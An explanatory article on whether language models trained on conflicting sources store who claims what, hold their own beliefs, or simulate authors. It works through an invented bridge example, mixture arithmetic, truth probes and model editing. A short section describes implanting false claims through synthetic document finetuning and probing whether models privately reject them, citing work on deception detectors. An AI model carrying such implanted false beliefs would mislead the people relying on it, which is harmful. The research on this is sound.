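# Source-relative knowledge in language models trained on conflicting texts

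## What is source-relative knowledge?

Source-relative knowledge is knowledge of the form "according to source S, p", separate from any belief about whether p is true. A source is where a text comes from, such as an author, a publication or a website. People have a lot of this knowledge. For example, a historian of astronomy can explain Ptolemy's system in detail, including its claim that the Sun goes around the Earth, without believing it.

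Source-relative knowledge matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from many authors who contradict one another. A model trained this way may store what each source claims, form a single view of its own, or do both. Developers who want to correct a model's answer need to know which, because the correction might change the model's own view or only its prediction of what some author would write.

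In an invented example, a language model's training data includes three texts that mention the same bridge. A county archive says the bridge opened in 1904, a travel blog says 1911, and a novel set in the county has it collapse in 1920. Someone then asks the model when the bridge opened. The numbers given for this example below are also invented.

### Training on many authors

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text makes the model very good at predicting that text. In *The Persona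 Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) list books, news articles, code and forum conversations among the training documents, and note that a model needs some model of Barack Obama to predict well how one of his speeches continues. A simulated speaker, or persona, is the character or author whose words a model is producing in a given context.

Pre-training doesn't check whether a sentence is true. In an example from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), the US health agency CDC describes COVID vaccines as safe according to most studies, while the website InfoWars links them to cancer. A model that has to predict both pages does best if it can produce each claim in the context where it appears.

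Ordinary pre-training does not label documents by origin either. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) added such labels by putting each document's web address in front of its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average performance of a standard one while using 33% less training data. From further trials with scrambled addresses and machine-written topic labels, the paper concludes that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Information about a text's origin therefore helps a model predict the text, and a model trained without labels has to infer the origin from vocabulary, layout and tone.

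Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's turns, and adjust the parameters to favour replies they judge helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues propose that this refines one of the many personas the model learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how complete this account is. A model's default view is the answer it gives consistently as its ordinary assistant, with no assigned role and no incentive to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether a default view is a belief.

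### What the archive claims, how good it is, and when the bridge opened

A question about when the bridge opened involves three separate matters. The first is the content of a source. The archive's page gives 1904, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The second is source reliability, meaning how often a source's claims are true, or the model's estimate of this. To measure the archive's reliability, one would check a few hundred of its dates against better evidence. The third is the year the bridge actually opened, which doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about it.

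A model could hold any of these without the others. It could reproduce the archive's date without having learned whether the archive is reliable. It could have learned that the archive is nearly always right without having been trained on its page about the bridge. It could be confident of 1904 without retaining where the date came from, just as people forget the source of most of what they know. "In the novel, the bridge collapses in 1920" is accurate source-relative knowledge, but it gives no reason to consider the novelist unreliable, since she was not reporting on the bridge.

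Experiments can vary a source's reliability while holding the claim fixed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) conflicting documents from made-up sources, so that attitudes to real newspapers could not affect the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference, which shows that repetition can override whatever estimate of reliability a model has. Because the documents were in the prompt, the finding does not show whether a model retains the source of something it read in training.

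### The mixture formula

Suppose that a model did nothing except guess which source it was reading and predict what that source would write. Its answers would follow a mixture formula:

P(answer | context) = sum over sources of P(source | context) × P(answer | source, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the context is all the text before the answer. Each source's weight is the probability that the current text comes from that source. The model averages the sources' answers using those weights.

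For the bridge, let the archive have weight 0.6 and the blog 0.4. The novel drops out because it gives no opening date. Each remaining source gives its own date with probability 0.95 and the other date with probability 0.05, which leaves some room for misprints and second thoughts. A question that mentions no source then yields

P(1904) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59

and 1911 gets the remaining 0.41.

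Now put a sentence in front of the question: "The deposit includes the surveyor's drawings and two letters from the contractor." It contains no date, but assume that it is nine times likelier to come from the archive than from the blog. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the sentence under that source. This gives 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for the archive and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the blog. Dividing by the total, 5.8, makes the archive's new weight about 0.93, and so

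P(1904) ≈ 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.89

No evidence about the bridge has arrived. Only the guess about who is writing has changed.

Pre-training rewards this sort of guessing. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured here in bits. If the archive and the blog supply texts in the proportions above, a model that always predicts the date with probabilities 0.59 and 0.41 has an average loss of 0.98 bits on it, compared with 0.29 bits for a model that could always identify the source.

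*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of the same form as the one in the bridge example, with a hidden "concept" in place of the source. In its theory, each training document comes from one concept, such as the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which moves from name to nationality to occupation. The model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The paper proves that as a prompt includes more examples, the weight settles on the right concept, provided that the concepts differ enough and that the right one belongs to the family behind the training data. The proof also assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, and that every document was generated by a hidden Markov model, a statistical process far simpler than English prose. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) also argues that next-word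 prediction equals inference about a hidden origin, but its argument requires that the order of the words carry no information. Real language meets this condition only approximately, for features such as topic.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on artificial sequences and compared their predictions with those of the exact Bayesian predictor. In one test, each sequence came from one of three families of source, with equal probability and no label, so the correct forecast was a weighted average of the families' forecasts. After four tokens, two-layer networks fell short of that forecast by about 0.02 bits. Four-layer networks cut the gap to about 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in another. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce mixture weights that nobody programmed in.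 However, the test used strings over 64 abstract symbols from three known families, so the result may not carry over to models trained on web pages.

The archive's weight of 0.6 is the probability that the present text came from the archive, not the probability that the archive is right. If copies of the blog post spread across the web until the blog's weight reached 0.9, the same arithmetic would give 1904 a probability of 0.14, even with no new evidence about the bridge.

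Real models seem to do more than reproduce the frequencies in their training texts. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models tend to favor the correct answer even though their training documents contradict one another. The paper also describes how frequency-matching can be mistaken for this tendency. Suppose half the texts give 1904 and the other half are split evenly among five wrong years. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives 1904 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.1. It favors 1904 over any single wrong year, so an incautious experimenter will conclude that it can identify the truth. The paper's main experiments avoid this error by including each mathematical problem exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5.

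### What does 0.59 mean?

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Imagine a model with one opinion about the bridge, a credence of 0.59 in 1904, and no memory of any archive or blog. When asked the plain question, it produces the same 0.59 as the mixture. The spread of the probabilities is also the same, 0.98 bits, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that, in general, this measure of spread does not distinguish variety in what a model might generate from a lack of knowledge.

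Post-training makes it even harder to infer a model's credence from its output probabilities. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express uncertainty in two ways, through the probabilities of its outputs and through the meaning of its words. An assistant might answer "1904, but I am only 59% sure" with a probability close to 1. Anyone who looked only at the probability of "1904" would think the assistant was certain. Nobody yet knows which of the two, if either, reflects a given model's credence.

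A better question names a source ("According to the county archive, when did the bridge open?") or includes a clue to the author, such as the sentence about the surveyor's drawings, to test whether the answer changes. The table gives the probability that each of three idealised models would assign to 1904.

| Prompt | Pure mixture of sources | One believer, sources forgotten | One believer, sources remembered |
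|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Plain question after an archive-like sentence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| "According to the archive" | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| "According to the blog" | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The right-hand column shows why questions that name a source cannot settle the matter alone. A local historian may have her own opinion about the bridge and also remember exactly what the archive and the blog say. A model might likewise have a single credence about the date and a set of source-relative facts stored next to it. It would pass every test for remembering sources and still have a view of its own. A model that works purely by the mixture formula would be an agent simulator, a system that models the beliefs of many possible speakers without having to hold any of them. The second row, where the prompt hints at an author but the question is about the world,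 distinguishes the two kinds of model.

Even the test in that row works only if the model treats the question as addressed to itself. If the prompt reads as an archive page to continue, a believer with a good memory will write 1904 regardless of its own opinion. The believer's credence also doesn't have to be 0.59. A model that had learned to trust the archive might put 0.97 on 1904 while still predicting 1911 for the blog, and then the plain question would already distinguish it from the mixture.

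Early evidence suggests that naming a source changes what models write. *According to* (2023) added instructions to ChatGPT's prompts, such as one to use only information attributable to Wikipedia, and scored how closely the answers quoted Wikipedia. Every such instruction led to scores about the same as or higher than those with no instruction, and opposite instructions led to the same or lower scores. These scores measure only wording, and a model could reproduce Wikipedia's phrasing without keeping any record of where Wikipedia and a blog disagree.

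### Edits, synthetic documents and probes

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from editing models and then examining their internals. A model edit is a deliberate change to what a trained model says or believes about a particular claim. In the standard form that Hase and colleagues describe, an experimenter picks a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and updates the parameters until the model completes it with "London". The request doesn't specify a source, so it is unclear which part of a mixture should change.

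Synthetic document finetuning is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise 40,000 documents of many types, including news articles and textbooks, then trained the target model on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that the model believes the claim afterwards.

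Researchers look inside a model by recording its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) deliberately creates a situation close to the bridge problem. It trains a model on two biographies of the same person that differ in a single attribute, then traces the scores of both conflicting answers inside the network. This can show whether both claims remain in the network after training, but testing whether the network marks one of them as true requires a different method.

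A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. Training sets the coefficients using examples with known answers and leaves the language model unchanged. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using the activations at the last token of each statement, at layer 35 of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements before applying it to the claims under study. For the bridge, one would give the model "The bridge opened in 1904" and "The bridge opened in 1911" and compare the probe's scores.

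A probe can score well without detecting belief, because it will use any pattern that sorts its training examples. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on questions alone to predict whether the model Alpaca would answer them truthfully. The probe did better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect) of about 65% at its best layer. Alpaca had not yet begun to answer, so the signal probably reflected the style of the question or false assumptions built into it. A pure mixture would also contain this kind of signal, as a prediction of what kind of speaker comes next.

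Probes can also mislead in the other direction. Slocum and colleagues caution against concluding that a model privately rejects an implanted claim just because a probe can tell the claim from genuine knowledge. Their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does, and they suspect that a probe could pick up on that difference whether or not the model disbelieved the claim.

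## Is a language model one believer, many simulated believers, or a store of claims?

It is hard to say what an edit should change in a model without deciding what kind of thing the model is. Some researchers treat a language model as an agent simulator with no beliefs of its own. Others argue that the right training can give a model beliefs in the same way that a person has them. An older tradition compares the model to a database, which people fill and consult but which has no beliefs. The choice among these views affects how one interprets a contradiction in a model's answers and whom one blames for it.

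### Andreas's incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes, as a person's state of mind influences what the person says.

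Andreas illustrates the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors come in three equally common types. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on them without information about who wrote what. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier predicted an author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the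 time.

The network had therefore learned to represent authors, but it had no consistent view of its toy world, since the articles it generated contradicted one another. Andreas generalises from this in a footnote, arguing that if a model learns from authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. Beliefs, he writes, "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

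The experiment shows that a model can represent its authors without having a view of its own, but not that models trained on real text have none. Nothing in the encyclopedia's world makes the A propositions true and the B propositions false, so working out which were true could not have helped the network predict the articles. Real authors live in the same world, even when they disagree about some things in it. The archive and the blog give different years for the bridge, but both will put it over the same river and date its opening after its completion. Representing these shared facts would help a model predict both sources.

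Andreas also reviews experiments on larger models. Lin and colleagues had written questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model must already have had true answers that it gave only when the text suggested a truthful author. A simulator would behave this way, but so would a believer that plays whatever part the prompt sets up.

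The idea that chatbots play parts has its own literature, following a 2023 article by Shanahan and colleagues. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends thinking of a chatbot that talks about its own consciousness as playing a character who discusses such things. This avoids both taking the character's words at face value and dismissing the model as a parrot. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more deflationary. It compares the prompts "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and "Twinkle twinkle". One reply is a historical fact and the other is a line from a nursery rhyme, but in both cases the model itself is only producing a likely continuation. On this account, a model that answers "1904" is not expressing an opinion about the bridge at all.

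### Truth as the standard for belief

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend the possibility that a model has its own beliefs, but they first reject an easy argument for it, that models know the capital of France and that whoever knows something also believes it. They reply that a person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing. A model might likewise carry information without knowing it.

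On their account, the snow lacks a state that has truth as its standard of correctness. If someone falsely believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, the falsity alone makes her belief defective, but she makes no mistake if she only imagines it. Pre-training, however, adjusts a model's internal states to predict text. A state that helps the model produce "1911" on the blog's page meets that standard even if the bridge opened in another year. An accurate internal model of the world is held to the same standard, because pre-training would favour a simpler, false one if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with pre-training alone do not generally have beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world.

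Post-training can change the standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness as well as to prediction. Truth then becomes part of the states' purpose, so they can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think connecting a model to the world through a camera could have the same effect, as could pre-training on text chosen for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on the purpose of the training.

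So Hofweber and colleagues disagree with Andreas less than the labels suggest. His argument is about models that learn to predict text by authors who contradict one another, and they also deny that models have beliefs if they have learned only to do this. The dispute is about what post-training adds.

They acknowledge a weakness in their case for post-trained models: raters reward answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true. If the raters trust the blog, they will reward 1911. The argument also leaves open how much truth-directed training is enough, and whether rewarding good answers about medicine changes the purpose of whatever internal state produces the date of a bridge. It gives a reason to think models can have beliefs, but it can't establish that a particular model has one about the bridge.

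Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every reply that assents, such as "yes" or "yeah". The replies that dissent get the same treatment. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether the bridge opened in 1904, and it gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.48, dissenting replies 0.32, and evasive replies 0.20. Excluding evasive replies, its credence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. The definition doesn't guarantee that its credence in "the bridge did not open in 1904" will be 0.4. If the model is asked about that proposition separately and its credence is also 0.6, the two credences add up to 1.2.

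Incoherent credences are a fault in a model that aims at truth. Suppose a model gives credence 0.6 to the claim that a bridge opened in 1904 and 0.6 to the claim that it didn't. We can score these credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower score is better. The pair scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the bridge opened in 1904, while the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50 either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts. A model that only predicts text has no reason to avoid this fault, because its training texts are themselves incoherent.

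The formula would return a number between 0 and 1 even for a pure mixture of sources, so getting a number does not show that there is a belief to measure. Hofweber and colleagues offer it as a measure of belief strength for models that have beliefs, and they warn that it would fail for a model that lies.

### Databases that record who said what

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, and tested this by having models fill in blanks in factual sentences. Roberts, AlKhamissi, Dhingra and others continued this line of work. Hase and colleagues describe a knowledge base as a tool in which people store information, with no aim of its own to contain only true or consistent information. They add that chatbots seem to be taking users away from search engines, which suggests that many people already use chatbots to look things up.

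How useful the comparison is depends on the kind of database. A simple one stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (bridge, opened in, 1904), and research on model editing uses the same format. A triple has no place for a source. If the database allows only one opening year per bridge, entering 1911 erases 1904. If it allows two, a query returns both years, with nothing to help the user choose between them.

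Other databases handle disagreement much better. Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's language editions share, lets an entry have several values for the same property, each with its own references. Editors can rank each value as preferred, normal or deprecated. An entry for the bridge could list 1904 as preferred, citing the archive, and 1911 as deprecated, citing the blog. In 2009, Gatterbauer and colleagues proposed "belief databases" for scientists who maintain a shared database and disagree about its contents. Users attach beliefs to entries, and can even record that Bob thinks Alice believes the bridge opened in 1911.

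A database can store conflicting claims without being inconsistent if it records the source of each. "The archive gives 1904" and "the blog gives 1911" are both true, and they lead to a contradiction only if someone drops the attributions and asserts both years. A model that gives 1904 for the archive and 1911 for the blog is also consistent, so a test that penalizes it for holding incompatible claims is flawed. It would be a fault if the model attributed both years to the archive, or if it answered 1904 to a question that names no source and 1911 to a paraphrase of that question.

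Unlike a database, though, a language model has no list of entries to inspect, and the wording of a query can change the answer. A database also needs a rule for answering questions that name no source. In Wikidata, people supply that rule by ranking the values. If a model consistently answers 1904 when no source is named, but can still report the blog's 1911, then something in the model selects 1904 as a rank would. By the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, this could be a belief, provided that training shaped it to pick out the truth. The database view then conflicts less with theirs than it first appears to.

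### Who is to blame for a contradiction?

Suppose a model dates the bridge to 1904 in one conversation and says in another that it turned 43 in 1954, which implies 1911. If the model is a believer, it has two beliefs that can't both be true, and it has failed as an inconsistent person does. If it is a simulator, it may have simulated two speakers who disagree, and there is nothing to correct. If it is a database, then according to Hase and colleagues its builders are at fault, since they are responsible for keeping it coherent. That is too sweeping for a database that attributes its claims to sources. Its builders should be held responsible for misattributed claims and bad ranks, but not for disagreement among the sources.

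Researchers cannot easily tell which verdict applies to a real model. Hofweber and colleagues point out that post-trained models face conflicting demands to reproduce the patterns of an inconsistent body of text and to be truthful, so an untruthful answer may still reproduce those patterns well. To separate the effects of the two demands, researchers would need to know how inconsistent the pre-training text was, and no one can check this for a large body of ordinary prose. Hofweber and colleagues therefore recommend pre-training new models on artificial text with a controlled amount of inconsistency.

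The same difficulty affects model edits. Say a developer edits a model so that it gives 1911 as the bridge's opening year. Asked directly, the model now answers 1911. Asked how old the bridge was in 1954, it answers 50, the age that follows from 1904. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes of a failure like this:

1. The editing method is at fault. It changed the reply to one form of question and left the rest of what the model had learned about the bridge as it was.
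2. The model is bad at keeping its beliefs consistent. Even a much better method would have left it saying 50.
3. The model was modelling its pre-training text and not stating a belief. The question about the bridge's age resembled local history writing, so the model predicted what a local historian would put.

The developer has the same evidence in all three cases, the model's answer of 50, but each case needs a different remedy. The first needs a better editing method, and the second needs a better model. In the third, the developer has to decide whose claims the edit should change, because standard edit requests don't include a source or other context.

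The developer could also ask for the ages of bridges whose opening dates were not edited. If the model often gets these wrong despite giving the right opening years, it may be inconsistent in general. Another check is to put the original question about age into several styles of text. If the answer changes between 50 and 43 depending on the style, the model is probably imitating different authors. Neither check is decisive, because errors about the unedited bridges might also come from imitating careless authors, and an editing method that tied the new date to one style of prompt would also make the answers change with style.

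### The Assistant as a character

The persona selection model is a recent attempt to combine a simulator with something like a single believer. In Marks and colleagues' more formal description, pre-training teaches the language model a probability distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further.

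Suppose the model starts with equal weight on a careful Assistant, who would say 1904 when asked about the bridge, and a careless one, who repeats whatever popular pages say and would answer 1911. Developers then train the model on two answers about medicine, each of which the careful Assistant is three times as likely to give as the careless one. The odds now favor the careful Assistant 9 to 1, so the probability of 1904 has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, even though neither training answer mentioned a bridge.

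Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds could then answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. This result is hard to explain on the database view, because the training did not target any claim about states. It makes sense if the training made the model more likely to simulate a nineteenth-century speaker.

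Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the language model itself, but consider it reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. An answer can then be wrong for two reasons. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known the right temperature. If the Assistant says that the bridge opened in 1911, the underlying model may represent 1904 as the true date and be portraying a mistaken Assistant, or it may not represent the correct date. A developer would want to change the portrayal in the first case and supply the missing fact in the second.

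They also discuss behaviour that does not fit any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model did a poor job of portraying an Assistant about whom it had learned incompatible things. That may be right, but if strange behaviour always counts as a poor performance of a coherent character, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

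It is easier to test whether the Assistant's attitudes appear only when the model writes as the Assistant. Without the usual dialogue format, post-trained models mostly continue text as pre-trained ones do. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no sign of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. But in another test, a user was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's sentence announcing the result. The model prefers one of the tasks, a probability problem about dice, and strongly disprefers the other, a plan to poison a city's water. It gave 88% probability to the side of the coin that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other side. The pre-trained version of the model typically put about 50% on each outcome in tests of this kind.

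This result fits poorly with the view that the model is a strict simulator, which should predict the user's coin regardless of the Assistant's preferences. If the Assistant's opinions about facts affected predictions in the same way, a model whose Assistant favoured 1904 would attribute 1904 to the blog too often. But the test was about preferences, and opinions about facts may not have the same effect. Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that such observations do much to settle how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

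### One interlocutor per conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid deciding whether models have real minds. For example, a system has a quasi-belief that a particular bridge opened in 1904 if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes this. He argues that the bearer of these quasi-beliefs is a virtual entity that belongs to a single thread of conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware it runs on.

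A virtual entity can be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Amazon's shopping cart, which keeps its contents from one visit to the next even though it runs on many machines around the world.

If Chalmers is right, when a model gives 1904 in one conversation and 1911 in another, two quasi-agents have disagreed and the model has not contradicted itself. Both may be speaking as the Assistant, so his position differs from the simulator view, which distinguishes believers by the speaker the model imitates. An edit to the model's parameters affects all its later conversations, and a default view is, on his account, a regularity across those conversations rather than the opinion of one long-lived mind.

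Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes the proposal for concentrating on the mechanics of the interaction and avoiding the more interesting question of what people are interacting with. Jonathan Birch objects that no lasting mind lies behind the character in a conversation, because several language models may help produce one thread. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer Birch and argue that characters could plausibly have minds of their own. If Birch is right, the beliefs that Andreas attributes to simulated speakers are not beliefs either, and nobody in the conversation believes anything about the bridge.

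A developer who wants to correct the date does not need to settle this question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether models have beliefs into two parts, one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. Experimenters can study both without first agreeing on a theory of mind.

### What each view predicts for the bridge

The three views are mostly compatible. Like the local historian with a good memory, a model might store its sources' claims, imitate their authors and still have an opinion of its own. The views conflict over whether a post-trained model has such an opinion, meaning a belief about the date that stays the same across contexts and governs what the model says when it answers for itself.

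The table lists what we would expect under each view. The last column covers an edit that changes the answer from 1904 to 1911 and mentions no source.

| View | Plain question | Plain question after an archive-like sentence | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Depends on the speaker the prompt suggests | Moves towards 1904 | 1911 for some speakers, 1904 for others |
| Single believer | The same year in every wording | No change | 1911, and the bridge's age changes to match |
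| Database without sources | Whichever year is in the entry | No change | 1911 replaces 1904; facts stored separately stay as they were |
| Database with sources | The top-ranked year | No change | Unclear: the edit could add a claim or change a rank |
| Persona selection | The year the Assistant would give | Little change, unless the sentence alters the picture of the Assistant | 1911 for the Assistant; other characters may keep 1904 |

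The archive-like sentence is again a hint that only a simulator should follow, so it can't distinguish a believer from a well-kept database. To tell those two apart, one could train the model to be more truthful about unrelated subjects, such as medicine, and then ask about the bridge again. A database would return the same year as before. If the answer moved towards the better-supported date, that would suggest the training had changed either the standard the model applies to its own claims or the character it is playing.

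## Does training on disagreeing authors leave a record of who claims what?

Training may leave a model with some memory of what the archive and the blog each claim about the bridge, whether or not the model has its own opinion. It could keep separate records, with 1904 stored under the archive and 1911 under the blog. It could instead hold a blend, a single set of probabilities that stays the same whichever source a question names. Those probabilities would reflect how often each year appeared in training, or how polished the pages were. Or it could hold orphaned claims, retaining both years as things people have written about the bridge but not who wrote which.

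A correct answer to "According to the archive, when did the bridge open?" is weaker evidence of separate records than it seems. A model that was not trained on the archive's page might still answer 1904, because it has learned to associate archives with accuracy and 1904 is the better-supported year. It would be inferring the answer from the type of source rather than recalling what this archive wrote. In their 2023 paper on personas, Joshi and colleagues asked how a model could learn such types.

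### Truthful and untruthful arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. They assume no author is truthful about everything. The CDC may be reliable on vaccines and the archive on bridges, but neither writes about the other's subject. To represent truthfulness in general, a model has to connect authors who are truthful in different areas.

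They propose that it does so by learning how the authors are grouped. They use "persona" in a special sense, for a cluster of similar authors, and call the individual authors agents. A persona λ generates agents, and each agent θ, with its own beliefs and style, generates text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

The mixture formula has a weight for each source, and the persona adds a level above the sources. A model that reads x can infer what kind of agent wrote it, and from that infer the persona. It can then predict that an author it has placed among the truthful ones will be truthful on a new subject. Joshi and colleagues hypothesise that models do this, and that they can do it only if truthful authors share recognisable features.

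To test the second half of the hypothesis, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on equations. Each operator has a true reading and a false one. For instance, the true reading of one operator might be addition, so that 3 and 2 make 5, and the false reading subtraction, so that they make 1. Each training example consists of an agent's name followed by an equation. A truthful agent uses the true reading of an operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful agent uses it with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

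The main experiment had seven agents and four operators. Agents A, B and C used all four. In one version, A and B were truthful throughout and C was untruthful, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on just two operators, with little overlap, so there was no cluster. Agents D to G used only three of the operators in training. D was untruthful on all three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were in between. Joshi and colleagues then had the network complete equations in which D to G used the fourth operator.

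When the training data contained a cluster, the network favoured the true reading for G and the false reading for D, with little variation over ten runs. Its answers for E and F varied much more. Without a cluster, its answers showed no clear pattern, and it mostly chose the false reading for G, even though G was the most truthful of the four. Joshi and colleagues explain that the fully trained agent most similar to G happened to be untruthful on the fourth operator.

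They also tested whether a linear probe could predict if the network was about to give a true answer. They used four agents and 8 to 20 operators, and reserved half of the operators for testing the probe. The probe did better when the truthful agents formed a cluster. Without a cluster, its scores varied widely, presumably because nothing it had learned from the training operators had to hold for the test operators.

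Further probes tested whether the answers themselves could be read from the network trained with a cluster. Just before the network answered, its last layer contained both the true and the false result, whichever agent was speaking. A probe recovered the true result in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, and the false one in 79% to 96%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation were right in at most 48% and 25% of cases respectively. The network therefore seems to have computed both results and then selected the one that matched the speaker.

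The network kept two readings of an operator apart and chose between them by type of speaker. This resembles keeping a separate record of each speaker's claims, but it isn't the same. The network had never seen G use the fourth operator, so its answer for G can't have been a memory of anything G claimed.

The setting is also easier than real text. Every equation comes with its agent's name, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer the author. Joshi and colleagues add that they made true and false answers equally easy to compute, and that real truthful authors agree with one another less than their truthful agents do.

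### Alpaca's answers after finetuning

Joshi and colleagues tested a real chatbot, Stanford's 2023 model Alpaca, on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of questions with popular wrong answers. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, and it reached an F1 of about 65% using only the question. The probe was at chance on the opening instruction and improved as it was given more of the question. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it was not just identifying topics that Alpaca knew well.

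They then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type has no effect on personality doesn't help answer a question about the climate. Even so, the share of truthful answers on the test questions rose from 39% to 74%. When they finetuned on false answers instead, it fell to 10%. Those figures come from an automatic grader. The researchers' own grading gave lower numbers but the same pattern, with 32% before finetuning, 58% after true answers and 7% after false ones. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise the score, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

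The improvement did not clearly carry over to a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions. The truthful share there went from 54% to 59%, each with a margin of error above ten points, though finetuning on false answers still cut it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues also note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. Alpaca may therefore have learned in part to contradict the question.

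Even taken at face value, the results concern a type of speaker rather than individual authors. The finetuning examples named no sources, and the test questions did not ask who believes what. As with the "Professor Smith" prompt, Alpaca could improve by giving true answers it already had available, without remembering any author. A model with perfect records of its sources might also improve, so the experiment can't rule such records out.

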